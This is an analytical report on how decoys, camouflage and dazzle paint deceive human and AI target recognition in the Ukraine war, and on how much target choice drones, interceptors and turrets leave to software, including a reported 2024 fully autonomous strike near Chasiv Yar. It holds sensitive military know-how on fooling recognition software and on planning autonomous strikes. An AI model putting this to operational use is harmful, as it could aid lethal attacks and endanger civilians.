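In the summer of 2022 Ukraine began using wooden copies of American rocket launchers. According to a Washington Post story that the Press Herald carried, the copies could look just like real launchers to Russian drones, which sent the copies' positions to ships in the Black Sea armed with cruise missiles. The Kyiv Independent's summary of that story, *Washington Post* (2022), cites a Ukrainian official who said that Russia fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at the copies within a few weeks.

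Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel and mining group, also makes dummies for the army, including howitzers, mortars and radars, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine decoy weapons exert fake military might and trigger Russian arms wastage* (2023). A Wall Street Journal report on Metinvest's website says that the company had supplied 250 dummies and that the Russians had struck about half. Militarnyi's *Invaders spend precision ammunition on Ukrainian weapon mock-ups* reports that Russian forces also hit a copy of a P-18 radar 55 kilometres from the front and presented the strike in a video as the loss of a very valuable Ukrainian system. They seem to have mistaken the copy for a real radar both when they ordered the attack and when they checked its result.

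The figure of one half comes from the manufacturer, Metinvest, and it doesn't show how often a dummy fools someone who looks at it. The Russians may have recognised some of the other dummies as fakes, and may never have noticed the rest. A Metinvest spokesman told Kyiv Post that if the Russians don't quickly target a new model, its makers conclude that they "got something wrong in the design".

### Who chose the Lancet's targets

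The Metinvest workshop also displayed the remains of a Lancet-3M, a Russian attack drone that had hit a fake radar. Mind.ua's *Metinvest launches production of fake military equipment* describes a video of a Lancet striking a dummy radar made from a wrecked car, which may be the same attack. Bad recognition software would be an obvious explanation, because Kalashnikov, the Lancet's Russian maker, had advertised the drone as "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target", according to CSIS's 2022 *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*.

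More likely, a person mistook the car for a radar before the Lancet was launched. Longer-range reconnaissance drones such as the Orlan-10 find the targets, and a crew then launches the Lancet, according to The Kyiv Independent.

In autumn 2023, videos began to suggest that Russia had upgraded the Lancet's software. One shows an 18 October attack on what appears to be an RM-70 rocket launcher near Toretsk, about 9 kilometres from the front. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone*, the operator first keeps the launcher inside a large square frame. A green border then appears around it with the words "target acquired", and the crosshair stays on the launcher until the strike.

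That order of events suggests that a person pointed the drone at the launcher and the software then stayed locked on to it, which would be terminal guidance. But software may have picked out the launcher before the recording starts. The border may also have only highlighted the target while the operator went on steering, as Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* pointed out in February 2024. Russia also chooses which videos to publish, so they can't show how often the lock fails.

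In the January 2024 clip that did most to damage the Lancet's reputation, the drone locked onto a sensible target, an armoured vehicle, but failed to stay on it and hit a pile of debris. The tracker may have drifted to a patch of the picture that looked similar. SOFX's *Advancements in autonomous warfare show Russian kamikaze drone targeting with AI* treats this as a weakness in selecting targets, but the failure was in tracking, and the drone accidentally attacked something that no person had chosen.

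Two or three weeks later, the journalist David Hambling noticed that the "target locked" message and the box had disappeared from new Lancet videos, and concluded that Russia had withdrawn the software. Three specialists told Breaking Defense that he was probably right. One of them, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation was possible. The evidence is thin, because Russia could have kept the guidance and hidden the box from the published videos.

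SOFX reports that later videos show the names of vehicle types instead of the general lock message. A program that only follows a patch of the image wouldn't need to identify the vehicle type, so the newer Lancets probably carry recognition software, but the names don't show who decided to attack. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Lancet footage shows strikes on artillery and rocket launchers but none on camouflaged targets. Those targets may have been missed by the software or by the reconnaissance crews who look for targets first.

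### Appearance and context

Recognition software looks for patterns it has learned, so it mistakes a dummy launcher that shows those patterns for a real one and misses a real launcher that doesn't show them. Better recognition helps little against a very good dummy, because a program that recognised every launcher perfectly would also accept a perfect copy.

People also judge by appearance first, as the ten Kalibr missiles show, but they can then ask whether the object makes sense where it is. A launcher that never moves is suspicious, because real crews drive away after firing. A heavy vehicle should have left tracks, and if it has just arrived, its engine should still be warm. Analysts can also compare images taken at different times. *How To Protect Yourself From Enemy Drones* (2024), a Ukrainian Armed Forces advice booklet for infantry, warns that the enemy studies photographs and video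 of the front and notices objects that appear, vanish or change colour.

Software could do some of this, since computers routinely compare pictures from different days and infrared cameras show heat. But an expendable attack drone usually sees a place once, for a minute or two, and carries no pictures from the day before. Kott argues more broadly in Breaking Defense that software replacing a soldier would have to see a moving object and work out what it was doing, which people have practised since infancy.

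Terminal guidance does not check whether the target is real. If a pilot marks a wooden launcher, the software will steer the drone into it as accurately as into a real one, so whether the dummy works depends entirely on the pilot and whoever found the target.

### Nets, cages and striped trucks

Covering a real vehicle causes the opposite mistake, where the software misses the vehicle. Netting breaks up its outline and hides its colour. In the tests by Stein and colleagues, training on artificially camouflaged pictures helped a lot with nets but much less with covers that also work against infrared. Comparable figures for camouflage seen from a drone are hard to find, although both armies must have some.

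Smoke hides a vehicle from both pilots and software. A pilot with a working link can circle until the smoke clears, but a drone in its final dive has only seconds, and its tracker may lock onto something else.

Armour can mislead recognition software even when crews don't intend it to. The cages and spikes they weld on to keep drones away from the hull also change the vehicle's shape on camera. The sheds on Russia's "turtle tanks" are an extreme case.

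In late spring 2026, when Ukrainian drones were hunting supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, Russian trucks appeared with paint that seems meant only to confuse software. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes two patterns, zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls, painted in white over most of the truck, including the wheels. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that such trucks no longer look like the images the software was trained on, although a person "can easily detect the disguise". UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls this weakness "brittleness". Khartia's technicians made the same complaint about AI weapons in general.

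The stripes make a truck much easier for people to notice, so Newdick thinks they are worth having only where no Ukrainian is likely to be looking, even through a camera. That seems to conflict with a Brave1 spokesman's statement to RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

Ukraine's American-made Hornet drone reportedly lets an operator choose an object, which the software may have flagged, and then attacks it on its own. This could allow one operator to supervise several drones. An operator who relies on the flags may never look at a truck the software didn't flag. Paint that fools the software could then save the truck without fooling the operator, even though a person approves every attack.

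How well the striped paint works is unknown, and there are reasons to expect only a modest effect. At 1,000 metres, each pixel from a camera with the narrow 20° lens in the earlier calculation covers about 27 centimetres of truck, so stripes of that width would blur into grey. The paint may barely show up on infrared cameras. Humphreys says that developers would need to retrain the software on thousands of images of painted trucks, after which the Russians could change the pattern. But Stein's results suggest that an image generator could supply many of those images. Newdick adds that a drone could be trained to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

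The same idea may have worked for a while with aircraft, and it worried people who build such software. In 2023 Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that the tyres made it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise a plane.

By November 2026 Russia was also putting out dummy soldiers. DonPress' *Z-канал показал, как армия рф пытается обмануть украинские дроны* (2026) describes broken-down cars beside supply roads, where uniformed mannequins and machine guns pointed at the sky imitate crews that shoot down drones. A pro-war Russian channel wrote that the decoys were there to distract Ukrainian attack drones. DonPress infers that the Russians want to fool drones trained to recognize the silhouettes of such crews and home in on them without human help.

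The Russian mannequins may be meant to deceive recognition software, but they could have other uses. Geekweek Interia's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* (2026) points out that they can also make human scouts think a road has more guards than it does. DonPress suggests that Russian units may be sending photographs of them to headquarters as proof that the road is protected. The mannequins are therefore poor evidence that Ukraine's drones choose their own targets.

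### Whether people or software are easier to fool

CSIS reported in a March 2025 study that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. A year earlier, Breaking Defense had written that machine vision was even easier to deceive than people. Neither supports its claim with measurements, and Breaking Defense names no source. Some of the people CSIS interviewed sell such software, and its study also lists camouflaged targets among the things that drones have difficulty tracking.

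CSIS is probably right about ordinary camouflage. Software processes the hundredth minute of video the same way as the first, while a tired pilot may overlook a gun barrel under a net. Software trained on many images of guns under nets may well find more of them than the pilot does.

Its claim about decoys is harder to believe, at least for a drone with an ordinary camera. A wooden launcher that looks real to a person will usually look real to the software too, and the person can also consider why it hasn't moved for days. An infrared camera would improve the software's chances of spotting the decoy, but the pilot can use one too.

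People have an even clearer advantage with new disguises, which the software may not recognise until its next update. Both reports are fairly old by the standards of this war, and software from 2026 is no doubt better at detecting the tricks its developers already know.

A crew does better with both recognition software and a pilot's judgment than with either alone, because the software can point out vehicles hidden under netting and the pilot can suspect a dummy when a launcher looks too good to be true.

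### What it costs to hit a dummy

Yuriy Ignat, a spokesman for Ukraine's Air Force, said a dummy costs $10,000 to $25,000 and launching one Russian Iskander missile costs up to $4 million, according to Online.UA's *The Air Force of the AFU uses military trickery during missile strikes*. At $4 million, an Iskander that hits a dummy costs Russia 160 to 400 times what Ukraine loses. These dummies are a much worse bargain against cheap drones such as the Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000, less than the cheapest dummy. Mannequins in scrap cars make more sense against such a drone.

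The table shows how much money a person's judgement saves. It assumes four dummies around each real launcher and no misses except by the FPV drone, whose cost of $800 per hit already includes them. An attacker who hits everything needs five hits for each real launcher. If a person correctly rejects half the dummies, the attacker needs three.

| Weapon | Cost per hit | Per real launcher, hitting everything | Per real launcher, rejecting half the dummies | Saving |
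|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with guidance module | $800 | $4,000 | $2,400 | $1,600 |
| Hornet | $6,000 | $30,000 | $18,000 | $12,000 |
| Iskander | $4 million | $20 million | $12 million | $8 million |

A missile is expensive enough to justify having someone study the picture for an hour before launch. FPV drones are so much cheaper that an army could use them to attack everything shaped like a launcher and still destroy far more value than it spent, because a modern launcher costs millions of dollars. Kott told Breaking Defense that Ukraine can't insist on perfection and that "in many cases 20 percent is good enough".

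This calculation leaves out some losses. While drones are hitting copies, the real launcher can drive away. Few drones reach targets far behind the front, so each one that does is worth more than its price. Attacking a dummy can also reveal the attacker's position. Mind.ua describes Ukrainian forces finding and hitting Russian artillery after it had fired at a dummy. Even so, armies that use up millions of drones a year could tolerate these losses, and decoys alone don't explain why they leave the choice of target to a person.

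Countering disguises puts civilians at risk, which explains better than the disguises themselves why a person still chooses the target. Software that accepts a looser match will recognize more striped or caged trucks, but it will also mistake more civilian vehicles for targets, and Ukraine's drones hunt trucks on roads that civilians also use. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that software trained on military buses should not apply what it has learned to school buses.

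Suppose 20 military trucks and 200 civilian ones use such a road in a day. A looser setting raises the share of military trucks that the software flags from 60% to 80%, and the share of civilian ones from 1% to 5%. The software then flags four more military trucks and eight more civilian ones. An operator who looks closely at each flag can reject most of those eight, but a drone that attacks whatever the software flags would attack them all.

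## Fuel tanks and incoming attack drones: where software gets more of the choice

If people stay in charge because of the danger to civilians, we would expect armies to give software more of the choice when hardly anything nearby could be mistaken for the target. Fuel tanks at oil depots and attack drones flying toward a city are two such targets. Software does get more of the choice in both cases, although a person usually keeps part of it.

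### A person picks the depot, software picks the tank

X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, writes software for long-range drones. According to its founder, who asked Chivers to withhold his name, a person sends the drone to a distant site such as a seaport, and the software helps it navigate there. The software then searches the camera image for a type of object it has been trained to recognise, such as a fuel tank, a warship or a parked aircraft, and steers the drone into one. The founder said that a small miss used to waste a 500-kilometre flight, but "now we train on an oil tank and it hits".

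Fuel tanks suit this method because they are big. From a kilometre away, a tank 40 metres across fills about 26 pixels of a 1,280-pixel image from a wide 90° lens, while a truck fills two. The image covers two kilometres of ground, so a drone that has drifted 300 metres off course can still find the tank.

Fuel tanks also don't move. A drone flying at 150 km/h takes more than three hours to cover 500 kilometres, and by then a decision to attack a particular truck would be useless. But a planner can study satellite pictures of a depot for a week before launch, and the tanks will still be there when the drone arrives. A person checks the target earlier than with an FPV drone, but may well check it more thoroughly.

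Whether this counts as autonomous target selection depends on how much the planner has specified. The American directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Twelve fuel tanks at a named depot could reasonably be called a specific group, but "any fuel tank within 20 kilometres" could not, even though the drone might run the same software in both cases.

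The founder, describing his own product, also said that drones with the software had hit fuel trains and air-defence radars, and that X-Drone had supplied more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons by late 2025. Andrii, a pilot who flew more than 100 missions with the software in 2025, described something closer to ordinary terminal guidance. He flew to an area where reconnaissance flights had already found a valuable target, then passed control to the software. His account supports the claim that the software can hit targets, but doesn't show that it usually chooses them.

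Oil sites are valuable enough to justify many failed attempts. Strikes on the Baltic port of Primorsk burned $200 million worth of oil, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody seems to have published how many of the drones in that campaign carried recognition software.

### Interceptors: the operator picks a radar track

Russia sends Shaheds, Iranian-designed attack drones that it calls Gerans, against Ukrainian cities almost every night. Ukraine increasingly relies on interceptor drones to stop them. In March 2026 its interceptors destroyed an average of about one Russian drone every 80 seconds. The total for the month was more than 33,000 drones of various types, twice as many as in February, according to Ukrinform's *Deputy commander-in-chief of AFU* (2026).

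Radar usually finds the target, because a small drone's camera can't search the whole sky. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously* describes what happens next in a system that the Ukrainian company MaXon Systems tested in combat in Kharkiv region. An operator selects a target on the screen and orders the attack. Software flies the interceptor to the area, where its onboard AI recognises the Shahed and locks on. The operator can cancel the attack at any moment.

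This is the interceptor that Fedorov said had automated 95% of the job. The defence ministry also said, in a press release quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian C-UAS technology can automate 95% of the full interception cycle*, that the operator selects the target and gives the command, so the remaining 5% includes the decision to attack. But the operator chooses a track on a radar screen, and the software then has to find the matching aircraft in its camera image. Hitting the wrong one of two aircraft flying close together hardly matters if both are Shaheds, but it matters a lot if the one it hits is Ukrainian.

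Merops, the interceptor system from Eric Schmidt's venture, combines a radar with Surveyor drones that fly at up to 280 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *More Than 4,000 Downed Russian Drones Prompt Merops Production in Germany*. An anonymous source close to the manufacturer told Annahar's *Drone vs drone* (2026) that AI handles recognition and final guidance, but that a human operator must approve every engagement. The manufacturer is secretive about the system. When LB.ua visited crews training on Merops in September 2026, the manufacturer's rules barred close-up photographs of the drone and of how it is launched.

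Fedorov said that Merops had a hit rate as high as 95%, but his government had just agreed to acquire the weapon, and the number of launches behind that figure isn't public. The count of more than 4,000 downed drones doesn't confirm the rate, because crews would have needed about 4,200 interceptors at a 95% hit rate or 8,000 at 50%. The Pentagon, which also uses Merops, had not disclosed a success rate per target by May 2026, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO nations size up an interceptor drone bazaar* (2026).

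Any such rate probably applies mainly to propeller-driven Shaheds, which fly at less than 200 km/h. *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) reports that about a third of the faster jet-powered Shaheds evaded interception in October.

### What speed takes away from the operator

A 280 km/h interceptor chasing a 200 km/h Shahed closes the last kilometre in 45 seconds, long enough for a pilot to steer. The interceptor can't catch a 600 km/h jet-powered drone from behind, so it has to meet the drone head-on. The two approach each other at 880 km/h and cover the last kilometre in about four seconds.

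On 8 December 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced a head-on interception of this sort against a jet-powered Geran-5. The interceptor used a new system from Perennial Autonomy, the company behind Merops. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) explains that the guidance must track the target, predict where the two aircraft will meet and correct the course in the final seconds, faster than any human operator could. The announcement included no date, place or unit for the interception, and one success is little evidence of how often the method works.

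Even at this speed, a person can choose the target. The operator can approve a radar track while the Geran is many kilometres away, then leave the last four seconds to the software. If each approval took ten seconds, approving all of March's successful interceptions across the whole country would have taken one person only about three hours a day. But Shaheds arrive in waves, so an operator may have dozens of tracks to sort at once.

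Some developers would therefore like to move people further back. Experts quoted by RBC-Ukraine in June 2026 expected a "hybrid model" in which people set the rules and supervise while AI carries out the interception. A month later RBC-Ukraine presented the LITAVR as the first fully autonomous interceptor of its type, able to take off and pursue a target by itself. Neither ability shows who approved the target. Ukraine's defence ministry still prohibited fully autonomous operation in August and required a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*

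### Turrets with a button, and perhaps without one

Gun turrets leave even less time for approval because they fire only at short range. A propeller-driven Shahed would cross a turret's range of, say, 1,500 metres in about 30 seconds, and a 600 km/h jet drone would cross it in nine. Faster drones can cut the time mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026).

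By May 2026, more than ten front-line units were using one type of AI turret. It detects drones, tracks them and calculates their flight paths, and the operator presses a single button to confirm the strike, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered turret that can shoot down FPVs*. The turret can also shoot down fibre-optic drones.

The developers of another turret, Sky Sentinel, describe no such button. According to Kyiv Post, they say a crew only has to position the turret and feed it radar data, and it detects, tracks and fires "all autonomously". The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) describes a $150,000 weapon that can engage drones autonomously but has a short range and trouble in bad weather. Both accounts describe what the turret can do, and a unit could still require an operator to approve each target.

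By October, Ukraine had installed 12 automated turrets, according to CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (2026). Air Force spokesman Yuriy Ignat said that turrets had shot down Geran-5s, which he had doubted they could do. He said machine vision finds and follows the target and reduces the risk of human error, according to Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*. It is unclear whether a person approves each burst. Tsvyok, the head of the ministry's AI centre, had said in July that turrets fire under an operator's remote control and that a person makes the final decision, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army*.

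In 2026 the official position was that a person still confirmed every engagement, and most descriptions of interceptors match this. The evidence is weakest for turrets, where a person's confirmation also adds the least. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument" because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. That is too strong for someone who has days to plan an attack on a depot, but an operator with six seconds and one button can do little more than trust the target marked on the screen.

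### Why these mistakes are rarer or cheaper

A Shahed has a triangular wing and flies alone against an empty sky. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor as a cylinder with four propellers at its tail, which looks nothing like a Shahed. Position and direction also help identify a drone, since one flying from the Russian border towards Kharkiv is very likely Russian.

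Incoming attack drones have no one aboard. If the software mistakes a Ukrainian interceptor for a Shahed, the army usually loses $1,000 to $3,000, and if it mistakes a bird for one, the interceptor is wasted. Near the front, though, a false alarm can kill a Ukrainian soldier.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air-defence systems, examines the missile strikes that brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020. People were involved in both launches. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights on the first day of the 2022 invasion, which removed the risk of an automatic weapon there shooting down an airliner, the worst mistake it could make.

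That advantage is lost where airliners and private aircraft are flying, so the same recognition software needs more supervision there. Altman (2026) reports in *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds* that the United States shipped 10,000 Merops interceptors to the Middle East to use against Iranian Shaheds. An interceptor's software would be unlikely to mistake an airliner for a Shahed in a clear picture, but an operator could send the interceptor after the wrong radar track.

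### What still goes wrong

False tracks remain common. Brigadier General Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, said in 2026 that current systems filter out up to half of false targets, according to Ukrinform. If a radar picture contains 100 real drones and 100 false tracks, filtering out half of the false tracks leaves 50, a third of the remaining targets. An army that sent one interceptor after each false one would waste $50,000 to $150,000 and could run out of interceptors before the last Shaheds arrived.

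Lebedenko proposes combining all the sensors into one system, because no single radar can detect every drone. He also wants algorithms to assign targets to weapons during mass raids, when people struggle to keep up. Combining the sensors would reduce false tracks that only one sensor sees, but a mistake in the shared picture could affect every weapon, since they would all be working from it.

There is a growing risk that turrets will hit friendly drones as interceptors and turrets defend the same cities. An interceptor may follow a Shahed into a turret's line of fire and be only metres from the Shahed by the end of the chase. Identification tags help if the turret receives their signals in time, but an operator who knows that an interceptor is in the air can simply hold fire.

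A drone that is shot down falls to the ground, and the wreck may still carry live explosives. Without air resistance, a jet drone hit at 300 metres while flying at 600 km/h would fall for about eight seconds and travel another 1.3 kilometres, while a propeller-driven Shahed at 180 km/h would travel about 400 metres. According to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), turrets near Kyiv engage jets on their final approach, so the wreckage is likely to come down near the place they are defending. Even after correctly identifying a Geran, the software still has to choose whether to fire now, over a block of flats, or two seconds later, over a car park. Sometimes it has to fire despite the risk to people below, because an intact drone would do more damage.

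At an oil depot, the people at risk are those who work there. A drone with software trained to recognise fuel tanks will fly into one even if a maintenance crew is standing beside it. A planner can choose an hour when few people are on shift, but if the drone has no link to an operator, nobody can call off the attack when a tanker driver arrives late. Outside depots, tanks may belong to a food factory or a petrol station. The Russian drone that apparently searched for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia shows that choosing targets with a distinctive shape does little to protect civilians when the drone is searching a city.

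### Target type against computing power

Frank Sauer, head of research at the Metis Institute in Munich, told Annahar that people should look at what AI does in each weapon and in what context. The table shows this for five types of target.

| Target | What software might confuse it with | How long a person's earlier decision stays useful | Who picks the particular object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tank at a known depot | Other tanks, mostly at the same site | Days or weeks | Software, at a site a person chose |
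| Shahed pursued by an interceptor | Friendly drones, false radar tracks | Minutes | Operator picks the track, software finds the drone |
| Shahed near a turret | Friendly drones, birds | Seconds | Software proposes, operator officially confirms |
| Truck on a supply road | Civilian trucks, wrecks | Minutes at most | Usually the operator |
| Soldier near the front | Friendly soldiers, civilians, the wounded | Seconds | Operator, with few known exceptions |

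Trucks are an intermediate case, because civilians drive on the same roads. The AI on Ukraine's Hornet drone can learn to recognise Russian supply trucks and attack one even after losing contact with its operator, according to *Ukraine's New Drones Give It Strike Capabilities That HIMARS Couldn't* (2026). The operator may already have marked the truck before contact was lost, in which case the AI provides only terminal guidance.

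Computing power doesn't explain well how much of the choice software gets. A ground turret can run a far bigger computer than any FPV drone can carry, yet the front-line model still has a confirmation button. Interceptors are small and fairly cheap, but their software has to find the target in the camera image by itself. CSIS found that Ukrainian firms build guidance modules that fit both small FPV drones and long-range ones, so drone size alone doesn't explain the difference either.

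X-Drone's fuel tanks are weaker evidence, because a drone that flies 500 kilometres can carry a better computer than an FPV drone for a small part of its price. Air defence targets are easy to tell apart, fast and unmanned, and any of these could be the reason armies delegate more. The comparison suggests that the target and its surroundings are better predictors of how much people delegate than the size of the computer. How little time people have also matters.

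The pattern reflects what armies allow, and companies can build drones that go beyond it. X-Drone has also developed quadcopters, which its founder told Chivers can attack Russian soldiers with or without a person in the loop. While the link to the drone holds, a pilot can abort an attack the software has chosen. If the link fails, the drone could keep searching for targets on its own, though it isn't clear whether any has done so.

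## The 2024 test near Chasiv Yar: ten drones told to attack whatever they found

Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs and part-owns the company Aero Center, said that quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in 2024 with no human in the loop. He told a reporter at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy hosted in London that the attack was a single test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made his account public on 10 June.

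### What Kokhanovskyy described

Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026). They then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched a set area for targets by itself. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The crew had no video either. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found what he called "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

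People still decided where and when the drones would search. The flight figures suggest that the search area was small. If a drone took ten minutes to fly 5 kilometres and its battery lasted 15 minutes, it had five minutes left to search, enough for another 2.5 kilometres at the same speed of 30 km/h. So the planners must have had a fairly good idea of where the Russians were.

The result hardly supports Kokhanovskyy's claim that "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Anything from one to ten hits would fit what the pilots found. Three drones may have hit three separate targets, one may have hit a truck with both soldiers beside it, or all ten may have dived on the same truck if they had no way to divide up the targets. By CSIS's estimate for ordinary piloted drones, ten would score one or two hits, so the test doesn't show whether the software did better or worse than an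 average crew.

### How good the evidence is

The whole story comes from one man, Kokhanovskyy, and accounts differ on his part in it. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, attributes the drones to Kokhanovskyy's company. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports that his present company took no part, although he has first-hand knowledge of the project. He also has a stake in the subject. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), he wants Ukraine to change its rules on autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that need a person only for the last step.

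Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test, and nobody has published footage of it. Niles writes that military officials didn't answer New Scientist's questions, though officials at a news conference said that people make the final decision. InternetUA, summarising Ars Technica, quotes a Ukrainian commander as saying his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. Both statements are about current practice, and neither rules out the test.

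Tom's Hardware calls the interview the most compelling evidence yet that an AI has killed people at its own discretion. People close to such projects rarely talk about them openly, but the evidence linking the drones to the bodies is weak. Russia was assaulting Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, and artillery and piloted drones were constantly killing soldiers around the town. The truck and the two dead soldiers could have been there before the ten drones arrived. Pictures taken just before and just after the attack, if any exist, would help a lot in determining whether the drones were responsible.

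The launch itself is easier to believe. Dev.ua mentions reports from 2023 of Ukrainian drones that found and attacked vehicles without human help. Bondar said in March 2025 that units could already build a drone that did this but chose not to allow it. A salesman inventing a result would also probably have claimed more than a couple of soldiers and one truck.

### An area where everyone counts as an enemy

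Software ordered to attack everything only has to find people and vehicles, because a planner has already decided that everyone in the area is an enemy. Where that is nearly true, the software rarely chooses a wrong target.

The planner's assumption has to stay true until the last drone has come down. A person could walk into a small search area during the ten-minute flight out. Several hundred civilians were still living in Chasiv Yar in the spring of 2024, so the planners would have needed to keep the drones well away from inhabited streets. According to InternetUA's summary, the method takes careful advance planning and risks attacks on friendly troops and civilians.

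Even an area with only Russians in it may contain people the law protects, such as soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A pilot watching the video has a chance to notice them and break off the attack, but nobody could have called off an attack in the test.

A pilot who uses terminal guidance may also be unable to call the drone back, but has seen the target shortly before the strike. In Kokhanovskyy's test, at least ten minutes passed between the last human decision and the first attack, and no one had looked at the particular person or truck a drone would hit.

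### What the crew could not find out

If the reconnaissance pilots had found no damage where one of the drones was meant to search, there would have been several possible causes. The table lists some of them, and each needs a different remedy.

| What may have happened | What the developers should do |
|---|---|
| The drone drifted off course and searched the wrong field | Improve navigation |
| Nobody was in the area | Choose the area better |
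| The software overlooked a truck under a net | Retrain it on more pictures of netted trucks |
| It found the truck but lost it during the dive | Improve the tracker |
| The charge failed to explode | Leave the software alone |

The crew of a piloted drone can usually rule out most of these causes because it watched the flight through the camera. The team behind the 2024 test could see only the ground afterwards, so it might have spent months retraining a recognition model when the fault was in the navigation.

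A few successful attacks would also show little about how reliable the software is. Suppose the drones made exactly three attacks, all on proper targets. Software that chose wrongly 60% of the time would still get three in a row right about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its choices are wrong, an army would need about 300 attacks in a row without a mistake, and somebody would have to check every one. With ten drones per test, that would take at least 30 tests.

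These drones also sent back no pictures for training their software. An army that relied more on drones without a link would have less recent footage to update that software, unless other drones collected it.

A drone without a link can't report which gun it attacked, so the strike is missing from DELTA's record and the next crew to attack the area doesn't know what has already been attacked. Somebody has to fly over and look, but they can't inspect a truck that has since driven away. Infantry who enter the area later may also come across drones that landed with their charges intact, in places nobody recorded.

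Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, writes in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that such an attack may leave no operator logs or video. This makes it very difficult to check whether the attack complied with the law of armed conflict or to establish who was responsible, and it makes violations easier to deny. If one of the ten drones had killed a civilian, the unit might have had nothing to show an investigator except the launch order and a map of the search area. The Russians held the ground, so they could have photographed the body and collected the wreckage, and they would have known more about the death than the unit did.

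A second drone with a working link can watch from higher up, as one did when Lipa's Bumblebee hit the warehouse at Borysivka. It can show what each attack drone hit, though seldom why one missed. But a crew that can see the area well enough to check the attacks can often choose the targets too, so there is much less reason to leave the choice to software. A recorder on the attack drone doesn't help much, because the explosion destroys it, and if the charge fails, the Russians may get the recording.

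### Why Ukraine didn't repeat it

Kokhanovskyy says the project has not moved forward since the test because of "existing limitations", dev.ua reports. That could refer to weaknesses in the technology or to restrictions on its use. Restrictions seem more likely, since he wants the rules changed. People in the defence industry also told New Scientist that the government currently prohibits AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel. According to Tom's Hardware, officials were already discussing with companies whether to loosen that ban. It isn't clear whether the ban was in force in 2024.

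The other explanations come from people who had no part in the decision. PCWPlus suggests technical limits and concerns about humanitarian law, especially the difficulty of telling enemy soldiers from civilians and from the army's own troops. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the attack must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better militarily. That goes further than the evidence, because a government can ban a weapon that works and, according to InternetUA's summary, nobody knows how well the drones chose and hit targets compared with pilots. Another academic called the news horrendous and spoke of a theft of human dignity, an objection that applies whether or not the test worked.

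The lack of any record may have been enough to discourage a commander, although no one involved seems to have given that as a reason. The army would have used up ten drones and learned little about what roughly nine of them did.

### What Ukraine has tested since

Kyrylo Budanov's public statements suggest that Ukrainian leaders became more hopeful about autonomous drones between 2025 and 2026. In August 2025, as head of military intelligence, he saw no "serious progress" on AI in weapons, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's intelligence chief explains AI use and future of 'combat robots'*. He thought AI weapons would come but did not exist yet, apart from individual elements such as target correction. This was about a year after the Chasiv Yar test, so either he didn't consider the test significant or he preferred not to mention it.

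On 23 April 2026 Budanov, by then head of the President's Office, told the Kyiv Security Forum that simply building more drones no longer solved the problem. Mazurenko (2026), in *Head of Zelenskyy's Office reveals Ukraine is preparing technological "presents" for Russians*, quotes him calling for autonomous systems that can identify targets independently. He said Ukraine already had such developments and they would soon surprise the enemy. Euromaidan Press (2026) notes that he gave no further details. He didn't say whether a person would still approve the target. A drone can identify a truck by itself and then wait for a pilot's approval, so he could have meant either an improved version of the Bumblebee's green squares or a drone that attacks without approval.

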